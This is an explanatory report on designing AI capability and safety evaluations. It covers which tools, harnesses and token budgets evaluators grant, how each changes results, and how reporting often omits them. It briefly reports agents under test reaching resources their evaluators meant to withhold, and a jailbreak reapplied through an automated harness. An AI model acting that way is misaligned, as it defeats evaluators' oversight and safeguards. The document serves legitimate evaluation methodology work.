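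Evaluators can have an advantage over attackers because a developer can, for instance, give them a version of the model with no safety training or let them fine-tune it for the dangerous task. That advantage largely disappears if attackers obtain the weights, whether the developer publishes them or somebody steals them. A theft could therefore make an earlier evaluation unconvincing even if the model and the test haven't changed. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart treat protection against theft as part of the safety argument wherever evaluators rely on special access.

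Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs with few resources but may not be able to match a state. Governments keep their abilities secret, so an evaluator cannot tell how strong the test needs to be. A state may have no use for a model that is worse than its own experts, but it might put a lot of work into one that offered a new method of attack or made an old one much cheaper. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart considered it extremely likely that existing evaluations missed important routes to harm or failed to draw out what models could do.

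Special access to the model does not make up for a missing tool. A model that never refuses still cannot scan a network without a scanner. To outperform an attacker, an evaluator needs at least the attacker's tools and some further advantage. The evaluator can install any free or commercial software the attacker uses, but matching tools the attacker has written privately is much harder. Anthropic and CSIS report that in 2026 some agents under test reached resources their evaluators had meant to withhold, so the tools an evaluator grants may not be the only ones available to the model.

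### How a tool changes the price of an attack

Many attackers can try again after a failure, and for them the cost of a success may matter more than the success rate. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from the AI testing company Irregular, proposes a measure called expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of its runs at $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. In another challenge, the success rate was higher, at 4.16%, but each run cost $40.18, so a success cost about $965.

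A made-up example shows how a better tool can lower the average cost of a successful attack. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of its attempts, and each attempt costs $200. An attacker needs 20 attempts on average, so a success costs $4,000. If the attacker adds a code analyser that raises the success rate to 20% and the cost of an attempt to $300, a success takes five attempts on average and costs $1,500.

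- Without the analyser: $200 ÷ 0.05 = $4,000 per success.
- With the analyser: $300 ÷ 0.20 = $1,500 per success.

Adding the analyser raises the cost of each attempt by 50% but cuts the cost of a success by more than half. An evaluator who left it out might wrongly conclude that the attack was too expensive for someone with $2,000 to spend.

These are averages, and any one attacker may do better or worse. Someone with $1,000 can afford five attempts without the analyser or three with it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 23% without the analyser and 49% with it.

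The calculation also leaves out the cost of obtaining the tool. If the tool is free to download, even the first success is cheaper. If the analyser costs $5,000 to build, the first success costs $6,500, which is more than an attacker would pay without it. Each success saves $2,500, so the attacker recovers the $5,000 after two successes and saves money from the third onward. A gang with a hundred targets would therefore build the analyser, though someone with a single target might sensibly do without it. The strongest credible tools thus depend partly on how many times the attacker expects to use them.

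Irregular notes that cost matters less when a failed attempt alerts the target or closes off the way in. A spy with one chance at a government network cares about the rise from 5% to 20% and very little about the extra $100. Irregular also warns that attackers' costs will differ from the evaluator's, and recommends leaving a margin for this. A skilled attacker with good infrastructure may pay less per attempt, and an unskilled one who cannot reproduce the harness may pay more.

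If the model never succeeds, evaluators can't calculate a cost per success. Irregular asks them to report how much they spent before giving up, including on tools and human help. A failure after $10,000 of attempts is much more informative than a failure after $2.

### The opposite error

An evaluator can also grant too much. Suppose the code analyser in the example is a commercial product with a licence fee of $500,000. The figure of $1,500 per success might then be fair for a large criminal organisation, but would badly exaggerate what someone working alone could do. The same problem arises if the evaluator allows a thousand attempts where the attacker could make only ten, or has an expert help the model whenever it gets stuck.

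CSIS describes a biology case in which the gap between users is very wide. In research reported in August 2026, scientists used specialised AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The work required expert researchers, specially fine-tuned models, software to filter the candidates, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A test that granted all of these would be informative about a well-equipped laboratory but would reveal almost nothing about a novice. In a separate trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many people completed a series of laboratory steps.

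Attackers may not use a capability even when it is available to them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that attackers adopt AI when it makes an operation cheaper, larger, easier to carry out or harder to detect, and that a benchmark score alone doesn't establish any of these. They point out that ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI did not record a notable increase in reported phishing attacks in 2023. Writing the emails may never have been what held criminals back, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

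Their phishing figures also predate agents that could carry out much of an attack themselves, and the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported shows that some attackers have since adopted such agents. But the general point still applies to an evaluator choosing tools. If no attacker in the specified group would bother to build a particular setup, success with it is little evidence of the risk from that group. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also recognise the opposite danger, that attackers may build a better harness than the one in a benchmark.

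A developer that overestimates a model may delay a useful product or withhold it from people who would use it for defence. CSIS cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Some of this kind of defensive work may not get done if a developer restricts a model because of an attack that no real attacker could afford.

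METR's guidelines guard against two other causes of overestimation, memorised answers and faulty scoring, but include no check on whether the attacker could afford the tools. METR is also cautious about letting evaluators dismiss successes, because a developer could use that freedom to lower an alarming score. It recommends altering and re-running a task only if the task has a clear bug or a new test with people shows that it is easier than the evaluators thought. A similar rule would make sense for tools. An evaluator who wants to discard a success because the tool was unrealistic should have to show that the specified attacker could not buy, build or borrow it.

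The choice of tools also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. If a test overstates the danger of a model behind an API, the developer loses some months of use but can relax the restrictions once better evidence arrives. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, even if it learns that the test understated the danger. The case for granting expensive tools that someone is unlikely to add is therefore much stronger before an open-weight release than before a limited trial with a few known customers.

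## The case for letting the claim decide the configuration

On a third view, neither configuration is better in general. The evaluator should first write down the claim that the result is meant to support, and then grant the tools that the claim is about. A hospital choosing a chat application needs a test of the product as sold, while a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a test with an attacker's tools. The mistake is to use a test of one configuration to support a claim about another, as when a developer cites a chat application's failures as evidence that attackers cannot misuse the API.

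*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the same fault in measurements of deployed AI systems, with examples from automated driving. An evaluation can fail because the measured event does not represent the claimed capability, or because the system operates outside the setting the claim covers. As a remedy, the paper proposes an "evaluation contract" that states the assumptions connecting the evidence to the claim, including the conditions of use the claim covers.

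Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), also starts by defining the evaluation's objective before turning to running tests and reporting results. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) does not cover tests of AI agents and refers readers to NIST's draft and to METR, among others, for advice on designing the harness. OpenAI has published more specific advice on which harness suits which claim.

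### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators distinguishes three kinds of claim and recommends a different setup for each.

| Claim | Harness and tools | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: a system can do a certain type of task when the setup draws out its best credible performance | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the elicitation guidance, the budget and cost, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed capability |
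| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another under the same conditions | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: a system's safeguards withstand a particular kind of attack | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant attacker | The behaviour at issue, the safeguards tested, the attack method, its harness and the budget |

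OpenAI wants evaluators to report how many samples refusals invalidated in a test of strong elicitation, whereas a test of safeguards is meant to measure refusals.

Only controlled comparisons require the same tools for every model. METR's time-horizon tests, for example, are controlled comparisons that use shared tasks and a small set of harnesses. If an evaluator instead gives each system its own best setup, OpenAI wants the report to label the result a comparison of whole systems.

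An evaluator testing safeguards needs to supply the tools an attacker would use. OpenAI cites a case in which experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its refusals) and used Codex to build a harness that reapplied it throughout a long interaction.

The standard for strong elicitation is what a capable user "would reasonably use", so the evaluator still has to specify the user. OpenAI adds that if a score is still rising as the budget grows, the evaluator should not present that score as the model's ceiling. The same caution makes sense for tools, because if the last tool added raised the score, another might raise it further.

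The playbook leaves open how to test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. OpenAI notes that a harness that lets a model work longer may also change which unintended behaviours an evaluator needs to watch for.

### A missing row for products

The hospital cannot answer its question with any of these tests. Strong elicitation may grant tools that the hospital's doctors will not have, a controlled comparison may use a harness that no product uses, and a test of safeguards covers only the product's protections.

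OpenAI comes closest by asking evaluators to use Codex as a "common floor" for its models, so that they run at least a baseline through an interface users are likely to rely on. But this baseline is a starting point in the search for the model's best performance, whereas a buyer wants to know how the product performs without that search.

A row for product assessment might look like this:

- **Claim:** This product, as its provider offered it on this date, helps a stated group of users do a stated task to a stated standard.
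- **Harness and tools:** The product's own tools, harness and safeguards, with the subscription and settings those users have. The evaluator adds nothing and switches nothing off. If people will work alongside the product, people like them take part in the test.
- **Evidence to report:** The subscription, date and settings, who wrote the prompts, which tools were available and which the product actually used, any changes the provider announced during the test, and which of the provider's other products the result does not cover.

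The evaluator needs to record which tools the product used, because a chat application with web search may still answer from memory. The evaluator also needs to count refusals. If a doctor asks about a lethal dose to treat an overdose and the application refuses, the product has failed at the task, even if the model could have answered.

### How often papers leave the configuration out

People can match a test to a claim only if they state both, and they often don't. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They used a DeepSeek model to sort 112,303 candidates and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated particular models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The odds of such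 a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

The full texts often leave out the details that would narrow these claims:

| What the full text states | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When the evaluation took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting the audit checked | 1.18% |

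Reporting is worse in abstracts. Only 2.2% of abstracts on models that can reason said whether reasoning was on, and many readers read only the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract says "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and a doctor who reads both reasonably believes it.

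The audit has some weaknesses. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain machine-readable full texts for only 25.7% of the papers, and medicine and education are overrepresented among them. The DeepSeek model extracted the data, although two people checked a sample of its work. The estimated share of abstracts with general conclusions was 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on which person's labels the researchers used to correct the model's output. Many papers that don't mention tools may have used none. Readers can't tell, but the omission doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that it does.

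Published benchmark results have similar gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and scoring measure. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For benchmarks of AI agents, where tools matter most, every combination lacked the evaluation plan and its limits.

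### What the proposed checklists ask about tools

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Item 9 covers tool use and retrieval (looking up documents for the model to read), and item 10 covers scaffolding, agent frameworks and how an interaction runs over several turns. Reporting both items would give readers most of what they need to know about a model's tools.

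Under item 5, authors are asked to say whether their claim is about the frontier of AI, a deployed system or a particular tier of model. This comes close to asking for the reference configuration, but passing depends only on the model's tier. A paper would fail if it presented results from GPT-5.4 mini as the frontier, but could pass if the results came from a developer's best model tested without any tools.

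Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit any of three core items: the exact model version, the declared frame from item 5 and, where it applies, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that these would take about two sentences. They chose reasoning as the core item on elicitation because most papers since 2024 leave it out, but by their own figures papers leave out tool use even more often, and it is not a core item. A sentence on tools seems well worth requiring for any model that can use them, and they could still add this requirement because the checklist is a draft open for comment. Its separate specification has a different rule for rejection, based on model version and evaluation date, which doesn't mention tools either.

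Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general Evaluation Card. (Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards are a separate project.) It asks evaluators to explain four things:

1. What a higher score should mean.
2. Whether the tasks draw on distinct skills, and which ones.
3. Which sources of variation the evaluator averages over and which stay fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions hold under other plausible definitions of capability.

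Tools belong under the third item, although Jo and Wilson's own examples are things like the wording of questions, model settings and earlier conversation. They represent the score on a question, φᵢ, as a sum:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying ability on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings, g(c) is the effect of context such as a system prompt, and εᵢ is random error. The dots leave room for other effects, so one could add a term t for tools. If the evaluator always uses the same tools, every score includes both θᵢ and t, and repeating the test will not separate them. Changing only the tools and running the test again shows how much that change affects the score.

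Adding a fixed amount to a model's score for each tool is probably too simple, because the same tool can help one model much more than another. A code analyser is of little use to a model that cannot understand its output. The evaluator would therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model.

### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" names no model, tools, users or date. A better version, with invented figures, might read:

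> In March 2026, the free version of chat application C, running model M with reasoning off and no web search, listed the correct diagnosis first in 52 of 100 unpublished written cases. The same model listed it first in 74 when we turned reasoning on and connected the model to a search engine for medical research and a database of drug side effects. We chose the second setup to represent what two hospital programmers could build in three weeks. We did not test either system with doctors or real patients.

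The 52 is the score for the as-deployed configuration, and the 74 is the score for the strongest credible one, given those programmers and that much time. A hospital that plans to use the free application should look at the 52, while one with programmers to spare should look at the 74 and might reasonably decide to build its own system.

The 22-point gap reflects both the tools and reasoning, because the evaluator turned on both. A third run with reasoning but no tools would help separate the two. If that run scored 65, adding the tools to a model that was already reasoning would account for 9 of the 22 points. With only 100 cases, each score has a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 points either way, so the evaluator would need more cases to measure a 9-point difference with any confidence.

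The same form works for dangerous capabilities, with a specified attacker in place of the programmers. One score is enough when a claim is about only one configuration. For example, a consumer group that wants to know whether a chatbot gives children bad advice can test the deployed product and doesn't need to test a version with stronger tools.

### Objections

Even when the claim decides the configuration, a developer that wants a reassuring result can make a narrow claim about a weak product, test it impeccably and say nothing about the API. Developers' reporting habits give some reason for concern. Reuel and colleagues found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the tests, and the developers supplied none.

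The best reply is that whoever relies on the result should choose the claim. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can specify the attacker and the tools before testing starts, and a hospital can do the same for its doctors. Publishing that plan in advance would make it harder for anyone to change the claim after seeing the scores. Reuel and colleagues' cards have a field for a link to such a plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks they cover. The objection still applies where no regulator or buyer can set the claim, though a precise claim at least lets readers see what the developer chose not to test.

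The choice of Codex raises a related worry, because OpenAI is recommending its own harness. Codex is a fairly harmless minimum when testing OpenAI's own models for dangerous capabilities. If it suits those models especially well, they will look more dangerous, which is unlikely to benefit OpenAI. The bigger risk is that a hurried evaluator will test only with Codex and treat the minimum as the strongest credible configuration.

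OpenAI also suggests Codex CLI, the open-source command-line version, as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. This could favour OpenAI's models, because a developer has good reason to train its models on the harness its customers use. Rival models may be less familiar with that harness, even though its code is open to everyone. It would be better for the evaluator to choose several harnesses in advance, which OpenAI's own table permits, and test every model in all of them. The set could include one harness from each developer and one from an independent group. Readers could then see whether a model leads only in its own developer's harness.

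Some people will object that decision-makers want one number. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they had little time for technical details and needed clear conclusions. Jo and Wilson consider a similar defence of simple benchmark scores, that they are easy to calculate and communicate and let developers work quickly. They accept such scores as working tools, but point out that people often reuse them to support claims the original test was not designed for.

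Someone making a single decision can usually be given a single score, as long as it is the right one for that decision. The hospital's summary can lead with the as-deployed score, and the regulator's with the score for the strongest credible configuration, both drawn from the same full report. Reuel and colleagues already do something like this by offering a plain-language summary and a detailed research view of the same record. An evaluator should not average the two scores, because the average of 52 and 74, which is 63, describes neither the free application nor the system the programmers built.

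The objection about cost is partly right, but a second configuration rarely doubles the bill, because both tests can use the same tasks and scoring. Suppose the tasks and scoring cost $60,000 to prepare, testing the product costs $5,000, and building and testing the strongest credible configuration costs $35,000. An evaluator who had planned to test only the product would pay 54% more to test both ($100,000 instead of $65,000), while one who had planned to test only the strongest configuration would pay about 5% more.

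The evaluator can sometimes save money by testing the product first. If the product crosses a capability threshold with its ordinary tools, the developer knows the product needs the extra safeguards, and the more expensive test can wait. If the product falls short, the evaluator still has to pay to test the stronger configuration.

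## How much added tools change the result

Testing a second configuration is worth the money only if the result might differ. The gap between configurations varies widely in published measurements, and in some of them the extra tools made the model perform worse. Many of these comparisons also change several things at once, so an improvement credited to a tool may have come from a better harness, a larger budget or further training. A fair test adds only the tool and keeps the harness, budget and model the same.

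### Tools priced in training compute

In their 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements that researchers had measured on very different tests. Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a general knowledge quiz may not represent the same amount of progress. They therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to do equally well without it. The calculation has four steps:

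1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute C, and measure its score without the tool.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same C that has the tool.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the tool would need to match that higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10 units of compute scores 40% on a maths test without a calculator and 60% with one. If a model without a calculator would need 50 units of training compute to score 60%, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 50 ÷ 10 = 5.

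Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments, and they often couldn't work out C′ exactly. They looked for cases in which a model with a tool beat a larger model without one, which gives a minimum for the gain. Toolformer, the 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a model that took only about 7 times as much compute. WebGPT, which answers questions using a browser, had a gain of more than 13 on one test. A method that lets a model look up similar text as it writes had a gain of more than 43 on one dataset and less on others.

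Most of the enhancements in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. But the review also covers prompting, harness design and ways of choosing between several answers, so this isn't a finding about tools alone. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a similar estimate of five to twenty times for elicitation in general.

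Davidson and colleagues aren't highly confident in any single estimate, but they think the estimates are informative together. Toolformer and GPT-3, for example, came from different developers, so tools may not explain the whole difference between them. The gains from tools are also narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic, while extra training compute tends to help with most tasks.

The main problem with these figures for an evaluator today is that their baseline is a model without tools. Most products now come with tools, so the evaluator needs to know how results change when a model that already has a terminal gets better tools.

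### What METR added to a terminal

In an experiment much closer to that question, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, fixing broken servers and answering research questions. Each task had a budget of 500,000 tokens. Even the simplest harness let the model run terminal commands and Python code.

Further training by OpenAI had by far the largest effect. In the simple harness, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%.

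METR then kept the June version and improved the harness in stages. It added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and organising the model's reasoning. It also rewrote the prompts, and finally trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together, these changes raised the score from 30% to 38%. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 points, and the increase was not statistically significant. METR also tried two open-source harnesses with the same model, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest harness.

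METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. The measured effect of training is probably somewhat too large, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the original GPT-4. A determined attacker might also achieve larger gains than METR did, since METR lacked full access to the model and left out several obvious techniques. Because METR changed the tools, the prompts and the method of choosing actions, nobody can tell how many of the 8 points came from tools.

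### Adding tools to the same model

Later experiments better isolate the effect of tools. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, then gave the same models 158 tools that act directly on applications such as a spreadsheet or a code editor. For example, installing an extension in the editor takes at least four steps with the mouse but one with the right tool. The researchers kept the agent program the same, ran everything three times and repeated the test with a higher step limit.

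| System | Screen only, 15 steps | With tools, 15 steps | Screen only, 50 steps | With tools, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 20.5% | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 35.3% | 40.1% | 43.3% |
| Agent-S2.5 (o3 plus a second model) | 36.7% | 42.1% | 47.1% | 49.5% |

o3 gained 12.1 points from the tools at 15 steps, but only 4.5 from raising the budget to 50 steps without tools. Claude 4 Sonnet gained more from the larger budget (9.9 points) than from the tools (5.1).

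Agent-S2.5, in the bottom row, also uses o3, but its harness includes a second model that locates things on the screen. Without the new tools, it scored 36.7% at 15 steps, compared with 8.3% for o3 in the standard agent. Adding the tools raised its score by only 5.4 points at 15 steps and 2.4 points at 50 steps. The tools had probably helped o3 in the standard agent mostly because it no longer had to click in the right place, and the second model had already solved much of that problem. So the value of a tool can depend heavily on the harness.

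The effect of added tools also depends on the task. Reviewers had marked 250 of the 361 tasks as ones the tools could make more efficient. Gemini's score at 15 steps rose from 6.3% to 24.9% on those tasks and from 9.8% to 9.9% on the rest.

These gains may be larger than an ordinary user would see. The researchers made some of the tools by having o3 write programs to solve the benchmark's own tasks, then packaging the 72 that worked. Reviewers removed tools that were useful for only one task, but the remaining set still suits this test unusually well.

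*MCPWorld* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten desktop applications. The model completed 70.65% of the tasks with the screen, mouse, keyboard and a terminal, and 75.12% when the researchers added tools for controlling the applications directly. With the application tools but no screen or terminal, it completed 53.23%. Nearly half of the failures in that last condition occurred because the tools did not cover what the task required.

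| Steps a person needs | Tasks | Screen and terminal | Application tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 73 | 90.41% | 90.41% |
| 5 to 10 | 83 | 72.29% | 74.70% |
| More than 10 | 45 | 35.56% | 51.11% |

The overall gain of 4.5 points is equivalent to nine more tasks, and seven of those were among the 45 longest. An evaluator who tested only short tasks would have concluded that the extra tools did nothing. (The paper's text says that scores fell on the middle group, but its own table shows a small rise.)

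Small differences like the one in the middle group can easily be noise. *ACED-Bench* (2026) repeated tests of current models without changing anything. GPT-6.1 Sol's fix rate, one of the benchmark's main scores, fell from 50% to 35%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 50% to 59%. An evaluator who had added a tool between the two Astra runs might well have credited the tool with the 9-point gain.

In chemistry, the benefit also depends on the kind of question. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) reports that an agent given a set of chemistry tools did significantly better on specialised tasks, but no better than the same kind of model without tools on general chemistry questions. On the general questions, it more often failed through small reasoning mistakes, which a chemistry tool does little to prevent. For biology, OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss don't separate the effect of the browser from that of the extra training.

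### When extra tools lower the score

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models on established tests of comprehension, reasoning and programming, with access to 30 sets of tools for looking things up, including web search, Wikipedia and a programming forum. With the tools, scores fell by 9.5% on average. Qwen-2.5 did worst on one set of programming problems, where its score dropped from 0.79 to 0.38. GPT-4 was mostly an exception, and its score on a maths test rose from 0.39 to 0.65.

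The experiment doesn't show that search tools make models worse in ordinary use. The researchers told the models to use the tools and counted only the runs in which they did, even though the tests were designed for models working without tools. A person who had to consult Wikipedia before writing each short program might do worse too. Tool use also gave the models 3 to 237 times as much text to read, and some of it was presumably irrelevant.

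Giving a model too many tools can lower its score, even when the tools are useful. Jia and colleagues normally showed each model only the tools for the application it was using. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its score fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. It used the tools less often, and the researchers blame the length of the tool descriptions. Just reordering the descriptions changed the score by 2.2 points.

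Descriptions of more than 50 tools can take up about 72,000 tokens before the model starts work, so Anthropic added a search tool that lets the model find the few it needs. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and the newer Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The model and the library stayed the same in each comparison, so much of the library's benefit to Opus 4 depended on how the harness presented it.

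If added tools fail to improve a model's score, that is not evidence that the model is safer with more tools available, because an attacker can leave out a tool that doesn't help. But an evaluator who connects every available tool may mistake a weak configuration for the strongest credible one.

### One product harness, two different answers

The largest published gains often come from changing the whole harness. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests many models in standard harnesses. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In December 2025, the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in HAL's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

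| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The score rose further, from 78% to 95%, after the team corrected grading errors and removed one impossible task. Tools and the harness did not cause that rise, so 42% and 78% are the figures to compare. The Claude Code run also cost less, $87 instead of $169, according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

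Opus 4.1's score fell by 9 points instead, but this is weak evidence because each score comes from a single run on a small set of tasks. The scores differ by multiples of about 2.2 points, which implies 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1 lost four tasks and Opus 4.5 gained sixteen. The HAL team doesn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

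Two months later, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reported a null result with the same model and the same product. It compared each developer's coding harness with one of METR's own on the time-horizon tests.

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's very simple harness in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results, so the two were about equal. For GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in only 14.5% of samples, but that difference was not statistically significant. METR suggests that coding products assume a person is checking in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its run by offering more help, although no user was present. METR also says that its connections to the two products were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better.

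The two studies used different tasks and baselines. CORE-Agent seems to have suited Opus 4.5 badly, which left a lot of room for improvement with Claude Code, while METR's harness was already adequate for the model. A large gain from a new harness can therefore mean that the old one was poor.

In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for wider patterns across HAL's results for 18 models. In the strongest cases, switching from HAL's general-purpose harness to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a specialised harness helped every model, but on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, a research harness helped some models and hurt others. Their data cannot separate the effect of tools from the effects of prompts, memory and the other parts of a harness.

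Memory alone can make a large difference, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. OpenAI reports a similar effect on its cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills, where GPT-5.5 does better when the harness condenses earlier work (compaction). A chart shows the improvement, but the text doesn't state its size. Compaction gives the model no new way to act on the network, so the improvement is a harness effect.

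### Larger budgets and newer versions

More tokens can also turn failure into success with the same tools. OpenAI cites an AISI test on a cyber range in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so going from 10 million to 20 million tokens helped about as much as going from 20 million to 40 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost only about $10.

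AISI used compaction to let the models keep track of such long attempts, so the effects of the budget and the harness overlap here. The finding may also be limited to hacking. METR's preliminary result barely changed when it gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million.

Further training can change an evaluation's result even when the model's name stays the same. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. If an evaluator had added a tool between the two versions, they could easily have attributed the improvement to the tool.

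### When tools matter most

| Main effect | Model and test | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | o3, desktop tasks, 15 steps (Jia and colleagues) | Application tools added | 8.3% to 20.4% |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet, same test | Application tools added | 30.2% to 35.3% |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop tasks (*MCPWorld*) | Application tools added to a screen and terminal | 70.65% to 75.12% |
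| Tools and instructions | Six models, standard tests (Song and colleagues) | Lookup tools added, with orders to use them | 9.5% lower on average |
| Tool search | Opus 4.5, large tool libraries (Anthropic) | Tools found by search instead of listed in full | 79.5% to 88.1% |
| Harness | Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench (*CORE-Bench Hard*) | CORE-Agent replaced by Claude Code | 42% to 78% |
| Harness | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, METR's tasks (METR) | METR's harnesses replaced by the developers' own | No significant difference |
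| Harness | GPT-5.5, cyber ranges (OpenAI) | Compaction switched on | Better, with no figure in the text |
| Tools and harness | GPT-4, mixed tasks (METR) | More tools, new prompts, choice among eight actions | 30% to 38%, not significant |
| Budget | AISI's cyber range (OpenAI) | 10 million to 100 million tokens | Up to 59% better |
| Training | GPT-4, mixed tasks (METR) | Original model replaced by the June 2023 release | 5% to 30% |

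Added tools seem to matter most when they let a model do something it otherwise does badly or cannot do. This was true of o3, which struggled to operate a screen, and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on long tasks. They matter much less when the model already has a terminal and a suitable harness, because it can often write a program to do the same job. The exceptions are likely to be tools that supply what a general-purpose program cannot, such as a private database or laboratory equipment.

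It is less clear whether the gap shrinks as models improve. Anthropic's search tool added 25 points for Opus 4 and only 8.6 for Opus 4.5, but most of that drop comes from Opus 4.5's higher starting score, which left far fewer failures to fix. The tool eliminated about 49% of Opus 4's failures and 42% of Opus 4.5's.

There is also evidence that better models gain more from added help. Newer models gained more from large budgets in AISI's tests, and Opus 4.5 gained more from Claude Code than the older models did. Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements start to work only once a model is large enough. A better model may no longer need help with an easy task, but it may be able to use a tool its predecessor could not, on a task its predecessor had no chance of completing.

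The benefit of a particular tool on a particular test will therefore probably shrink over time, while the gap on the hardest tasks may not. The experiments that isolate the effect of tools all used models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot establish how much tools help today's models. An evaluator with limited money should probably start with a terminal, a well-matched harness and a generous budget, then pay for specialised tools where the remaining failures suggest they would help.

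## What safety thresholds require evaluators to grant

A developer that tests a model against a safety threshold has less freedom to limit the tools it grants, because its policy may specify how hard its evaluators have to try. OpenAI's policy is fairly explicit that evaluators assume the model has an attacker's tools when they judge what it can do, and consider the actual product only afterwards, when they judge whether release is safe.

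### Capability first, the product second

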